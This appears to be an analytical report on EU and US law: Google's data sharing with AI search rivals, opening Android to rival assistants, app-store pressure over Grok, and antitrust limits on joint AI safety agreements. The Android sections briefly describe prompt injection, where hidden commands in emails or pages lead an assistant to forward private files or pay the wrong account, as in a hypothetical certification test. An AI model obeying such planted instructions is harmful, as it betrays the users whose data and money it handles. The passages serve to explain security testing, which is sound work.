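Competition law and the DSA also overlap in a dispute about who can compete with Google in search. Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people search for and which results they see and click. Google must first anonymise any personal data.

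Google began offering such a dataset in March 2024 but released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words over 13 months. That rule and a related one removed at least 90 per cent of unique queries. Google also excluded AI chatbots. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample, according to PPC Land's *Google loses fight to strip 90% of unique queries*.

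On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a specification decision that sets out what data Google must share. The data include each query, any correction to it, the user's language, device type and approximate region, and the results on the page and their positions. They also include which results the user clicked and the time spent on them. Google must include searches through AI Overviews and the first query of each AI Mode session. The Commission considers Gemini another way into Google Search but left the terms for sharing Gemini's data to later talks.

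Rivals will receive the data in daily batches, at least seven days after the searches took place. Before sharing them, Google must anonymise the records in four steps:

1. It removes account names, IP addresses, exact times and other identifying details, as well as the web addresses behind ads.
2. It deletes queries that contain rare terms or are unusually long. More than 50 signed-in users must have searched for each word, name or number in a query during the previous 13 months, and the query must be shorter than a limit that about 95 per cent of unique queries in its language meet.
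3. It checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users that day shared the same combination of region, language and device. If not, it gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record.
4. It links no more than three closely related queries from the same person, so that rivals can learn how people rephrase a search without seeing a longer history.

The threshold of 50 users removes between 10 and 20 per cent of unique queries. It removes far less than Google's rule because it applies to the parts of a query, so a new combination of common words can pass. A small search engine receives few unusual queries, which are the ones it most needs in order to improve.

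### Who can use the data, and for what

An applicant must have offered a search engine in the EU for two years, or be a company less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment. It also needs at least 50,000 monthly EU users. An independent auditor must check the applicant's safeguards before it receives anything and regularly afterwards. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page lists these conditions and a five-year limit on each company's access.

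ChatGPT search had been available for two years at the end of October 2026, shortly before sharing is due to begin. Anthropic brought web search in Claude to Europe in May 2025, so by the same calculation it would have to wait until May 2027.

Recipients may use the data to improve how a chatbot finds and ranks web pages, but not to train the general-purpose model behind it. The order could help a rival assistant give more accurate and current answers without directly making its model more capable. Recipients must also keep the data separate from other datasets and delete them after 13 months.

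The dataset would also help measure how AI Overviews affect publishers' traffic, because it shows what people do when one appears. But recipients may use it only to improve search, so they could not analyse it on behalf of newspapers. Researchers studying that effect still need to use the DSA's procedure.

Google may charge the cost of preparing and delivering the data, plus a reasonable return on the capital used. It may add a further margin for very large companies, which the decision defines as those that meet the DMA's financial thresholds for gatekeepers. OpenAI meets them, so it could pay more than a smaller search engine. Google had until November 2026 to complete the dataset and has until January 2027 to set the price. Sharing must begin that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

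### Google's privacy objection

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, warned that Europeans' searches "would be exposed to unfamiliar companies, without adequate anonymisation", PPC Land reported. Google had said in April that its security team needed less than two hours to link searches in the Commission's draft dataset to named people, including some searches about pregnancy. People search for things they would not tell their families, so the objection is serious even though Google also benefits from keeping the data.

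The Commission replied that Google's test was not a realistic attack. Between 10 and 15 engineers had worked on it with outside experts and extensive computing power, and without the security controls that recipients must use. Google had shown carefully chosen examples, which did not prove that an attacker could find a particular person, identify who had made searches picked at random or expose many people at once. The Commission had also strengthened the draft after the consultation by raising the minimum group size in the third step from 50 to 1,000.

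The Commission's experts tested whether someone could link separate searches by the same user. For searches on similar topics in a group of 1,000, the chance of a correct match was as low as 10 per cent. For unrelated searches, the success rate was close to that of random guessing. Google found an error in the experts' report, which gave a success rate of 20 per cent for very similar searches in a larger group when the correct figure was about 50 per cent. The Commission called this a clerical mistake that did not affect its conclusions.

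The remaining disagreement is partly about what "anonymised" means. Google argued that identification must be practically impossible before the data leave the company. The Commission accepts a small risk of identification after the technical steps and relies on contracts and audits to make it insignificant. Contracts can deter a legitimate search company from trying to identify people, but they offer much less protection if a criminal steals the data. The Commission addresses that risk with encryption, restricted access and a ban on copying the data to staff devices.

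Anu Talus, chair of the European Data Protection Board, sent the Commission the board's comments on the draft in May (Talus, 2026). The board appreciated the attempt to put joint guidance into practice but warned that the measures might not achieve anonymisation in other circumstances, and urged the Commission to monitor their practical effect. The final decision provides for a review every two years, and the Commission can reopen it sooner if new testing shows that the safeguards do not work.

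### Whether "search engine" means the same in both laws

Google argued that chatbots were virtual assistants, so their providers had no right to its data. The Commission disagreed and classified chatbots that search the web as search engines. ChatGPT's status as a search engine therefore gives OpenAI the right to request Google's data under the DMA, but also subjects the company to duties under the DSA.

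| | DMA right to search data | DSA's strictest duties |
|---|---|---|
| Legal definition | A "digital service" that searches websites | An "intermediary service" that searches websites |
| Minimum monthly EU users | 50,000 | 45 million |
| How a company qualifies | It applies and passes an audit | The Commission designates its service |
| Part of a chatbot covered | The search function | The search function, and possibly the rest |

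The difference between "digital" and "intermediary" could matter in court. If judges decided that ChatGPT is not an intermediary because it writes its own answers, OpenAI could avoid the DSA's duties for search engines and keep its right to Google's data. If they decided that a chatbot does not search websites in the required sense, OpenAI would be free of those duties but would also lose its right to the data. Google could therefore weaken the DSA designation of its main rival if it won its argument about the DMA.

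The user thresholds create a much larger practical gap. A chatbot with a million EU users can qualify for Google's data without taking on the DSA's strictest duties. This makes sense for competition, since small rivals need the most help. But the audits required for access cover privacy, security and plans for improving search, not whether the chatbot's answers are accurate or safe.

The Commission's reasoning under the DMA may also make its work under the DSA harder. To show that chatbots qualify for the data, it distinguished the language model, which writes the text, from the component that searches the web, and argued that the search component works like an ordinary search engine. OpenAI could use the same distinction to argue that the answers ChatGPT gives without searching the web fall outside its designation. The Commission would then have to argue instead that the chat function is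 a "related system".

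## Opening Android to rival assistants: access against safeguards

On 16 July 2026, the Commission ordered Google to share search data and decided how it must open its Android operating system to rival AI assistants. Competition law requires a gatekeeper to give rivals access, but security and content rules often rely on the same gatekeeper to block dangerous software. An assistant that can read a user's email and place orders can also leak the email or make purchases the user didn't authorise.

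### What Google must open, and by when

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating-system features that its own services use. The European Commission applied this duty to 11 Android features, many of which had been available almost exclusively to Google's assistant, Gemini. About 60 per cent of mobile users in Europe have Android devices.

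| Purpose | Feature | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | No |
| | Wake word, even with the screen off | No |
| Understanding the user's situation | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | Yes |
| | Context-aware intelligence, such as unprompted suggestions | Yes |
| | Live data from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
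| Acting for the user | Structured integration with apps | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Yes |
| | Control of system settings | Yes |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models | No |
| | The rival's own on-device models | No |
| | Running in the background | No |

An assistant can act in apps in two main ways. With structured integration, it performs tasks that an app's developer has chosen to offer, such as sending a message. Google must support this in several of its own apps, including Gmail, Calendar and Maps. With screen automation, the assistant opens an app in a separate virtual window and operates it as a person would, for instance to order groceries while the user does something else.

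*Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, counts 12 features rather than 11. It lists integration with Google's own services separately, whereas the Commission includes access to Google's apps under structured integration.

Google must make these changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year, until Android 19, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so that a user could call one for messages and another for music. The duties also cover Android phones from other manufacturers. Google may not reserve a feature for the user's default assistant. When it adds a function to any of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini.

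### What changed after the April draft

The European Commission's draft measures, published on 27 April, would have given all apps equal access to the features, according to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026). The final decision lets Google restrict five of these features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards.

As Wolters Kluwer points out, these are nearly the same features that matter most to rivals. Without certification, an assistant could still respond to its wake word and answer questions, but it could not use Android's new tools to book a taxi in another app. The Commission did not restrict live sensor data, even though this includes the microphone and the screen. This may be because apps can already ask Android users for permission to use them.

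The final decision also gives Google more time than the draft, which had set deadlines in early 2027. The draft required a public version of every implementation report, while the final decision automatically requires one only for the final report on each feature.

For some features, the Commission also replaced instructions about programming interfaces with a description of the result Google must achieve. Outside developers can test a documented interface and complain if it fails, but they will find it harder to prove that Gemini gets a better result by some other route. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None* had already found fewer numerical benchmarks in the draft than in the Commission's 2025 decision on Apple, which set figures for the speed and delay of a Wi-Fi feature. One advantage of the broader wording is that it will still apply if Google redesigns Android.

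### Who certifies an assistant

The legal basis for restrictions is an exception in Article 6(7). A gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of its operating system, virtual assistant or other features, but it must justify them. Integrity roughly means that the system keeps working as designed and other software cannot tamper with it.

Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must start accepting applications. Each assessment may take at most four weeks. According to the European Commission, both Google and independent third parties will certify assistants, and Google may not add commercial requirements.

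These certifiers are only partly independent of Google. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google approves the outside certifiers, can revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause immediate and serious harm to users. The decision does not specify how strong that evidence must be.

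The criteria must be transparent, objective, precise and non-discriminatory, but some are hard to measure. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning risks that arise when software acts on its own. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems and have a process for checking the assistant's resilience. The assistant must also have "advanced reasoning capabilities", a condition that has little to do with safety and might exclude a simple assistant that does one job reliably.

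In the Apple decision, which concerned connected devices such as headphones and watches, the Commission had refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from Article 6(7). It reasoned that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but had settled on integrity alone. It also rejected trust as a criterion, because only the gatekeeper could judge it. The Android criteria on a developer's reputation come close to requiring that kind of judgement from Google.

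Wolters Kluwer considers the two decisions contradictory and suggests that the Commission sees AI agents as a different kind of risk. That would be a good reason to treat them differently, since an AI agent, unlike a headset, can read someone's messages and then make purchases. But the difference in risk does not explain why Google should appoint the body that reviews its refusals.

### Security, privacy and the charge of pretext

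Google objected to the April draft partly because it would "mandate access to sensitive hardware", according to Beebom's *EU could soon force Google to share its most powerful Android AI*. The technical concern is real because language models do not reliably distinguish a user's instructions from text they read while carrying them out. An attacker can therefore hide a command in an email or web page, a technique called prompt injection. A chatbot that follows such a command may write something false, but an assistant with access to other apps may forward private files or buy something.

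Gemini is also vulnerable to prompt injection, which is a reason to test every assistant, not only those from Google's competitors. But each additional assistant with deep access to Android gives attackers another target, and a small developer may take longer than Google to fix a flaw.

On 28 September, Google asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision (Digital Policy Alert). Google argues that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026) and that the Commission's orders weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*).

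Google also asked the court to suspend the search-data order while the case continues, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The article mentions no such request for the Android decision. Google would find it harder to show urgency there, because it has until August 2027 to comply.

Some critics see a conflict between the Android decision and the EU's own security and privacy laws. The decision requires Google to open more interfaces, while the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to limit the ways attackers can reach those products, including through external interfaces. In April 2026, *The DMA Compliance Trap*, from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, proposed a compromise in which any app could have ordinary access, but an assistant would need certification under the Cyber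 Resilience Act for deep access to the system.

The Commission adopted a similar division but gave Google a large role in certification. EPICENTER's version is attractive because it would have relied on public standards instead of a competitor's. But the timing would have been difficult, because the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply only from 11 December 2027, four months after Google must open Android. The Act also lets most manufacturers assess their own products, so certification under it would not always involve an outside check.

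Data protection law raises a separate problem, because users can consent to an assistant reading their messages, but the friends who wrote those messages have not consented. The assistant's provider still needs a lawful basis for processing the friends' data and may process only what it needs. The same rules apply to Gemini. Formally, the DMA does not conflict with data protection or cybersecurity law, because Article 8 requires gatekeepers to comply with both when they carry out their DMA obligations. In practice, Google has to decide how to reconcile these requirements, and it will be tempted to choose the interpretation that keeps more of Android closed.

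Other objections concern the scope of the DMA. *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argued that the Commission was using rules for an operating system to shape a separate market for AI services. But a duty to open an operating system mainly helps companies in other markets, so this objection would apply to much of Article 6(7). Apple (2026) argued that the draft extended access "beyond the use cases a gatekeeper pursues with its own services". The Commission had taken the opposite view in its decision on Apple's own system, which allows rivals to use an open feature for new purposes.

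Google's competitors have long called its safety arguments a pretext. The US Supreme Court refused Google's 2025 request to pause an order opening its Play store to rival stores. Google had warned of irreparable harm to Android. Epic Games, which had won the case, answered that Google was relying on "flawed security claims" that a jury and an appeals court had already rejected, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Asks US Supreme Court to Pause App Store Overhaul*.

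Google could still be right about AI assistants despite that defeat, since an assistant can do more damage than a rival app store. A better way to test whether its safeguards are a pretext is to check whether Gemini would pass the criteria that Google sets for others. If Google published Gemini's results from the same outside certifier, rivals could compare them with their own.

### A banking assistant that Google refuses

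Suppose a start-up builds an assistant for people who share bills, and a user tells it to pay Marta what he owes her. The assistant needs central access to stored data to find the amount in his messages, and screen automation to open his bank's app and prepare the transfer. Google may require certification for both.

The start-up applies on 3 May 2027 and must have an answer by 31 May. During testing, the certifier sends the user a message with a hidden instruction to pay a different account, and the assistant prepares that payment. A refusal on this ground would be easy to defend, because the test is relevant and repeatable and can be applied to Gemini too. The start-up should fix the flaw and apply again.

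If Google instead refused because the start-up was too new to have a reputation, its justification would be much weaker. The start-up's age is not evidence that its assistant threatens Android's integrity, and the Commission's reasoning in the Apple case would help the start-up. Google would plainly break the law if it required the start-up to use Google's payment service, since it may not impose commercial requirements.

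The start-up could first go to the appeal body that Google appoints. It could also complain to the Commission, which can fine Google for breaching a specification decision but does not have to take up every complaint. The DMA sets a target of 12 months from the opening of proceedings for a non-compliance decision, so a final decision would probably come long after the features become available on 1 August. The Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases. The start-up could also sue in a national court.

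The bank provides a further safeguard, because EU payment law generally requires two-step authentication for online payments, and the user would normally have to approve a transfer before any money moved. This makes certifying the assistant less risky, but it doesn't protect the messages. Certification could therefore allow an assistant to prepare payments but not to confirm them.

### App stores and the calls to remove Grok

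Certification controls what an assistant can do on a phone. Apple and Google can also keep an app out of their stores because of the content it produces. Politicians and campaigners asked them to do so in January 2026, during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images.

On 9 January three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján, urged the companies to remove X and Grok until X dealt with the problem. They noted that both companies had quickly removed apps for reporting sightings of American immigration officers a few months earlier. They warned that inaction would undermine the companies' claim, in public and in court, that official app stores are safer than other sources. A coalition of campaign groups made a similar demand on 14 January.

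Neither company removed either app. X announced its restrictions on Grok's image editing the same day as the coalition's demand, but regulators in several countries were also pressing it, so it is hard to tell how much effect the calls had. Stores can also pressure a developer privately, for example by holding back an update, and outsiders may never learn that they did.

Removing X and Grok from the app stores would have had a large but incomplete effect. When Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American stores for almost four weeks in early 2025 because of a law on foreign ownership, people who already had the app could keep it but could not update it. X and Grok also work in web browsers, outside the app stores' control. Removing X would have cut off new users from a great deal of lawful speech, while removing only Grok's separate app would not have affected the account that posted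 images on X.

The App Store and Google Play are both very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), so Apple and Google must assess and reduce the risks from the apps they offer. The Commission's questions to both companies about nudification apps show how it can use this duty to reach many small developers, including some outside Europe, through companies it already supervises.

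### What remains when apps have other routes

The DMA makes that approach less effective. Article 6(4) requires gatekeepers to let users install apps and app stores from other sources. Android already allowed this, and Apple began to allow it on iPhones in the EU in March 2024. If Apple removed Grok from its own store, xAI could offer the app to Europeans through a rival store. If that store had fewer than 45 million EU users, it would not be subject to the DSA's strictest duties, though it would still have to deal with reports of illegal content.

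A less serious example dates from February 2025, when the rival store AltStore PAL offered iPhone users in Europe a pornography app called Hot Tub. Apple bans such apps from its own store. It said that it did not approve of Hot Tub but that EU law required it to allow the distribution. Apple had checked the app through notarisation, a basic review for malware and other security threats that it applies to iPhone apps from any source. Passing that review does not mean that an app meets the App Store's content standards.

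Article 6(4) contains an integrity exception much like the one in Article 6(7) and lets gatekeepers offer settings that help users protect their security. These provisions can justify a malware scan, but they don't obviously let Apple or Google block a secure, working app because of the images it generates.

Certification for Android's restricted features would not fill the gap. xAI would not need a certificate for Grok to generate images inside its own app, because that does not require reading other apps' data or controlling them. Even if Grok were certified, Google's power to suspend it would depend on harm to users, and the people in Grok's pictures were often not its users.

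Google has also kept some control over Android apps by requiring developers to verify their identities. In August 2025 it announced that Android would install apps only from verified developers, even when the apps came from outside the Play store. The rule would take effect in four countries in September 2026 and expand to others later. Verification gives the authorities someone to pursue when an app breaks the law. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, objected that it would also extend Google's control to apps that Google does not distribute.

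The EU's ban on nudification systems applies to the provider however people obtain the app. It works reasonably well against xAI, which has assets and users in Europe that it wants to keep. An anonymous developer with neither has much less to lose, and removal from the two main stores is often the quickest sanction available against such developers. Rival stores weaken that sanction most if they respond slowly to complaints.

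Reducing a platform owner's control can also benefit users by letting them install apps the owner has removed. Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers, in October 2025 after the US Justice Department asked it to. American iPhone users had no rival app store to install it from.

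## When safety cooperation between rivals breaks competition law

Google's certification scheme for Android creates a conflict between one company's safeguards and its rivals' need for access. A different conflict arises when rival AI developers agree on safeguards. Much of that cooperation is lawful, but the legal risk rises sharply when they agree to hold back a product or slow its development. American courts do not accept protecting the public from danger as a defense.

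### How American courts judge an agreement

In *Standard Oil* (1911), the Supreme Court limited section 1 of the Sherman Act to unreasonable restraints of trade. *Disapproval of Quick Look Approval* (2022) recounts that for decades afterwards, courts used either the per se rule or the rule of reason to decide which restraints were unreasonable.

The per se rule applies mainly to agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, which judges know from long experience to be harmful. A plaintiff has to prove only that the rivals made the agreement.

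Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that American courts decide most antitrust cases under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market. The defendants can then show a benefit to competition, such as a better product. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Courts sometimes use a shortened analysis, called a "quick look", for agreements whose harm is obvious to anyone with a basic understanding of economics.

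### Why danger to the public is no defence

The leading case on safety is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred its members from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would produce cheap, inferior work and endanger the public. According to the official summary of the case, the trial court ruled against the society without deciding whether this argument was true, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and they do not accept a defence "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable".

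AI developers that agreed to slow down could not defend themselves by proving that racing makes models more dangerous, because Congress chose competition and only Congress can make an exception. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) reports that courts have consistently rejected defences based on safety. The Supreme Court took the same approach to social aims in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on benefits for college athletes.

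The courts ordered the society not to publish any opinion that competitive bidding was unethical, and the Supreme Court also rejected the engineers' argument that this order violated the First Amendment. Developers would gain no protection by writing their agreement into a code of ethics.

The Court accepted that ethical rules can promote competition. For example, customers can't easily tell whether a model will leak their data, so a common standard might help them compare models and buy with more confidence. This argument is much weaker when the danger is to people other than the customer. If a terrorist used a model to make a pathogen, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, and preventing their deaths is not a benefit to competition as American courts define it.

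### The European tests

EU law has a closer equivalent to a safety defence. The first question under Article 101 is whether an agreement restricts competition, either by object or by effect. A restriction by object is so harmful by nature that the European Commission does not have to prove its effects. The Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) explain that this category is narrow and that whether an agreement falls within it depends on the agreement's content, aims and context. According to their sustainability chapter, evidence of a genuine environmental or social aim can cast reasonable doubt on whether an agreement has an anti-competitive object, in which case the Commission has to examine its effects.

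Companies can also defend an agreement under Article 101(3), even if it restricts competition by object. They have to prove that it meets all four conditions for an exemption: it produces efficiency gains, which can include safer products; it gives consumers a fair share of those gains; it restricts competition no more than the gains require; and it leaves real competition in place.

The guidelines illustrate this with an imaginary agreement among almost all washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, which account for 35 per cent of sales. Buyers of those models would pay at least €40 to €70 more, but the average buyer would recover the money within one to two years through lower electricity and water bills. Advertising had failed to change what people bought, and the makers would still compete on price and innovation. The agreement would probably qualify for the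 exemption.

For AI, the hardest condition to meet is that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. "Consumers" here means the developers' customers, although the guidelines also count benefits to wider society if those customers are among the beneficiaries. Suppose a three-month delay costs European users €500 million in lost value but lowers the probability of an accident that would cost the same users €600 billion by 0.1 percentage points. The expected benefit is €600 million, which exceeds their loss. If the probability falls by only 0.05 percentage points, the expected benefit is €300 million and the agreement fails the condition. The companies must substantiate their figures, but nobody can yet estimate such probabilities precisely.

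Another line of EU cases, beginning with *Wouters* (2002), lets professional and sporting bodies restrict competition where a legitimate aim requires it. However, the Court of Justice held in *Superleague* (December 2023) that this exception does not cover restrictions by object.

EU competition law treats joint standards more leniently. According to Bird & Bird's *The new EU regime for horizontal agreements*, the previous guidelines normally accepted a standard if anyone could take part, the procedure was transparent, nobody had to comply, and access was on fair terms. The 2023 guidelines add a safe harbour for sustainability standards. To qualify, participants must remain free to exceed the standard and may not exchange commercially sensitive information unnecessarily. They must also hold no more than 20 per cent of any affected market, unless the standard causes no significant rise in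 price or fall in quality. A standard that fails one of these conditions needs an individual assessment but is not automatically unlawful.

The guidelines do not mention AI safety, so developers would have to rely on this safe harbour by analogy. It also excludes agreements that limit the participants' output of the products concerned.

### Two agreements about cleaner cars

A case against German carmakers shows how competition law can treat agreements between rivals about a product's harm to the public. According to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021), the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in July 2021. The two companies and Daimler had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a liquid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust, and agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and the distance a car could travel between refills. The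 Commission's *Antitrust* press release says they colluded for more than five years to avoid competing on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

The Commission treated this as a restriction by object, because Article 101 expressly mentions limits on technical development. It was the first cartel decision based only on such a limit, so the Commission cut each company's fine by 20 per cent. Daimler revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €727 million. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW Group insisted that the talks had "no influence whatsoever" on its products. That would not have been a defence, because companies can restrict competition by object without carrying out their agreement, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* notes. AI developers could likewise break the law by agreeing to a pause,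 even if they never carried it out.

In the American case, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW accepted emissions terms with California in July 2019 that were stricter than the federal government's plans. The Justice Department investigated whether the four had illegally agreed with one another. The U.S. Department of Justice (2020) later told Senator Sheldon Whitehouse that the announcement had looked like such an agreement because it had a single signature block and the words "we all agree". Investigators found that each company had made its own agreement with California, and the department closed the case in February 2020, as AP reported in *Administration ends antitrust probe of 4 automakers, Calif*.

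Whitehouse (2020) suspected political interference and called the department's answers to him "incomplete to misleading". The department denied interference and argued that ignoring collusion because its aim was popular would itself be political. Whoever is right, the case shows how much discretion the authorities have. A government that wanted faster AI development could investigate a safety agreement it disliked, and the investigation would burden the developers even if it found no violation.

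Under the EU guidelines, an agreement to do no more than the law requires restricts competition by object, while an agreement to do better may be lawful. The Justice Department, by contrast, considered the environmental aim irrelevant and asked only whether rivals had agreed. A pause in AI development is hard to classify under the EU guidelines because it might make models safer but also delay improvements that customers want.

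### Four agreements between AI developers

The table applies these rules to four agreements that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google might make. No court has ruled on any of them.

| Agreement | Likely treatment in the US | Likely treatment in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of attacks on models | Rule of reason, low risk | Low risk if the reports omit commercial plans |
| Adopt a common safety test | Rule of reason, low risk | Low risk if the test is open and voluntary |
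| Hold back any model that fails the test | Uncertain, with a serious per se risk | Probably restrictive, but an exemption is possible |
| Set a ceiling on training compute or a release date | Probably illegal per se | Probably a restriction by object, with an exemption unlikely |

Developers already share some information about threats. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an information-sharing agreement. A report that a certain prompt defeats safeguards helps other developers fix the same weakness and contains nothing about prices. The competition law risk comes from commercial details included with the threat information, since a report about an unreleased model may reveal what it can do and when it will launch. Developers can reduce this risk by sending reports through a neutral body that removes such details.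 They should also decide separately how to respond, because an agreement to ban the same customers would look like a boycott.

A common safety test is only slightly riskier. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to one in 2025, when each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models. In a letter to the carmakers (*Case AT.40178*, 2021), the European Commission's competition department accepted joint minimum quality requirements for parts because each company could set stricter ones. AI developers could agree on a minimum in the same way, but agreeing not to exceed it would repeat the carmakers' offence.

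The law becomes much less certain when developers agree to act on the result. Felstead analyses four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which one developer's failed test leads others to pause work on similar models:

- If each developer pauses voluntarily, without any understanding with the others, there is little antitrust risk, because section 1 requires an agreement.
- If they sign a contract to pause, Felstead sees a "considerable risk" that a court would treat it as an output restriction and condemn it per se.
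- If each makes a separate contract with the same auditor, the effect may be similar, though an independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the case for the rule of reason.
- If a law requires the pause, developers do not break antitrust law by obeying it.

An agreement under which each developer holds back only its own failed models is easier to defend. A developer can release its model as soon as it fixes the problem, and one company's failure does not stop another's work. In the EU, developers could compare this agreement to the phase-out of inefficient washing machines, and the guidelines tolerate a temporary loss of competition that has no lasting effect. In the United States, they would have to persuade a court that the rule of reason applies and then show that the agreement benefits competition, not only that the models are dangerous.

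Developers can avoid much of this risk by making commitments to a government instead of to each other, as the carmakers did with California. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds, which makes an illegal agreement harder to prove but also weakens the commitments.

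A ceiling on training compute, the computing power used to train a model, is the hardest of the four to defend because it limits every developer, including one that has found a safe way to train a larger model. An agreed release date removes competition over speed whether or not the models are ready. Both closely resemble the output restrictions that American courts condemn per se, and managers who make such agreements can face up to ten years in prison. In the EU, the developers would have to show that a rule based on test results could not achieve the same safety with less harm to competition.

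### Legal duties and petitions to government

A government can protect joint action by requiring it, but usually not by just encouraging it. In the United States, a state can shield companies from federal antitrust law only if it has clearly adopted a policy of replacing competition and actively supervises their conduct. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but it does not authorise them to agree on limits with one another. Approval by federal officials does not create immunity either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies could be guilty of price-fixing even if government employees had known of their programme and tacitly approved it.

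EU law is similar. Article 101 does not apply if national law requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. In 2001, French farmers' and slaughterers' federations agreed on minimum beef prices during the mad cow disease crisis. The agriculture minister had urged them to, but the Commission still fined them.

A legal duty on each company can make a joint agreement harder to justify. Under the guidelines, an agreement is not normally indispensable for meeting an obligation that the law already places on each company. The AI Act requires each developer of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so developers could not defend a pact merely as a way of complying. They would have a better case if the pact set a substantially higher standard or achieved the same result sooner or more cheaply.

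Rivals may also lobby together. Under the American *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, they can jointly ask a government for a law, even one that would restrict competition. The Commission's competition department accepted the carmakers' common position on future emissions laws, provided they did not use those talks to coordinate their market conduct.

This protection covers a joint request to the government, but not a private agreement to act before the government responds. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that they had illegally fixed prices, even though they were seeking to change the law. AI developers may therefore ask Congress together for a mandatory pause, but they take a serious risk if they agree to pause until Congress acts.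 The distinction between a public request and a private agreement is central to *Buist v. Anthropic*, a suit over the 2026 call to slow AI development.

### Shared databases and "content cartels"

Online platforms have cooperated on safety for much longer than AI developers. Many compare uploads with shared lists of hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known files. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, supplies hashes of child sexual abuse images. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube built a similar database for terrorist material and in 2017 founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which now runs it.

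These databases are similar to shared attack reports. A platform learns from a match that another member has identified a file, then decides for itself whether to remove it. An antitrust plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition, because the members do not exchange prices or business plans and there is no legitimate market for child abuse images.

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek raised a different concern, about power over speech, in her 2020 essay *The Rise of Content Cartels*. She used "content cartels" to mean arrangements in which platforms coordinate the removal of content or users without adequate oversight. If one company wrongly classifies a video as terrorist propaganda, the error can spread to every member, and the person who uploaded it may never learn why it was removed. Small platforms are especially likely to accept a large company's judgement because they lack the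 resources to check each file.

The problem is less severe for child abuse images, which the law defines fairly clearly, than for terrorist material. Context matters more there because journalists and human rights groups publish some of the same footage as terrorist groups. Starting in 2017, YouTube's automated systems removed many videos of the war in Syria that activists had collected as evidence of war crimes.

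Douek argues for transparency and independent oversight of such cooperation, not for ending all of it. Competition law does little to provide either safeguard. The same gap would appear if AI developers shared a list of dangerous users. If one company wrongly flagged a biologist, she could lose access to every leading model, and an antitrust court would ask mainly about the effect on the market.

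The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) makes cooperation on content more public. Under Article 45, the Commission encourages platforms and search engines to draw up codes of conduct on illegal content and systemic risks. The codes on hate speech and disinformation gained formal status under the Act in 2025. Article 35 lists cooperation through such codes as one way very large services can address risks, so OpenAI could now use these codes for ChatGPT.

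The codes are voluntary, though according to a recital, the Commission may take an unexplained refusal to participate into account when it decides whether a company has broken the DSA. This puts considerable pressure on companies to participate but does not compel them, and Article 45 requires the codes to respect competition law. The Commission is unlikely to prosecute companies for a code it helped to write, but an excluded rival could still sue in a national court.

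### The reforms that Felstead weighs

Felstead thinks most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge but that uncertainty about the law deters it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what the industry may do together. Felstead offers little evidence that this uncertainty has prevented useful work. He names no project that a developer abandoned because of antitrust law, and OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead with joint evaluations without new guidance. Those evaluations covered only public models, however, and testing each other's unreleased models would carry more legal risk.

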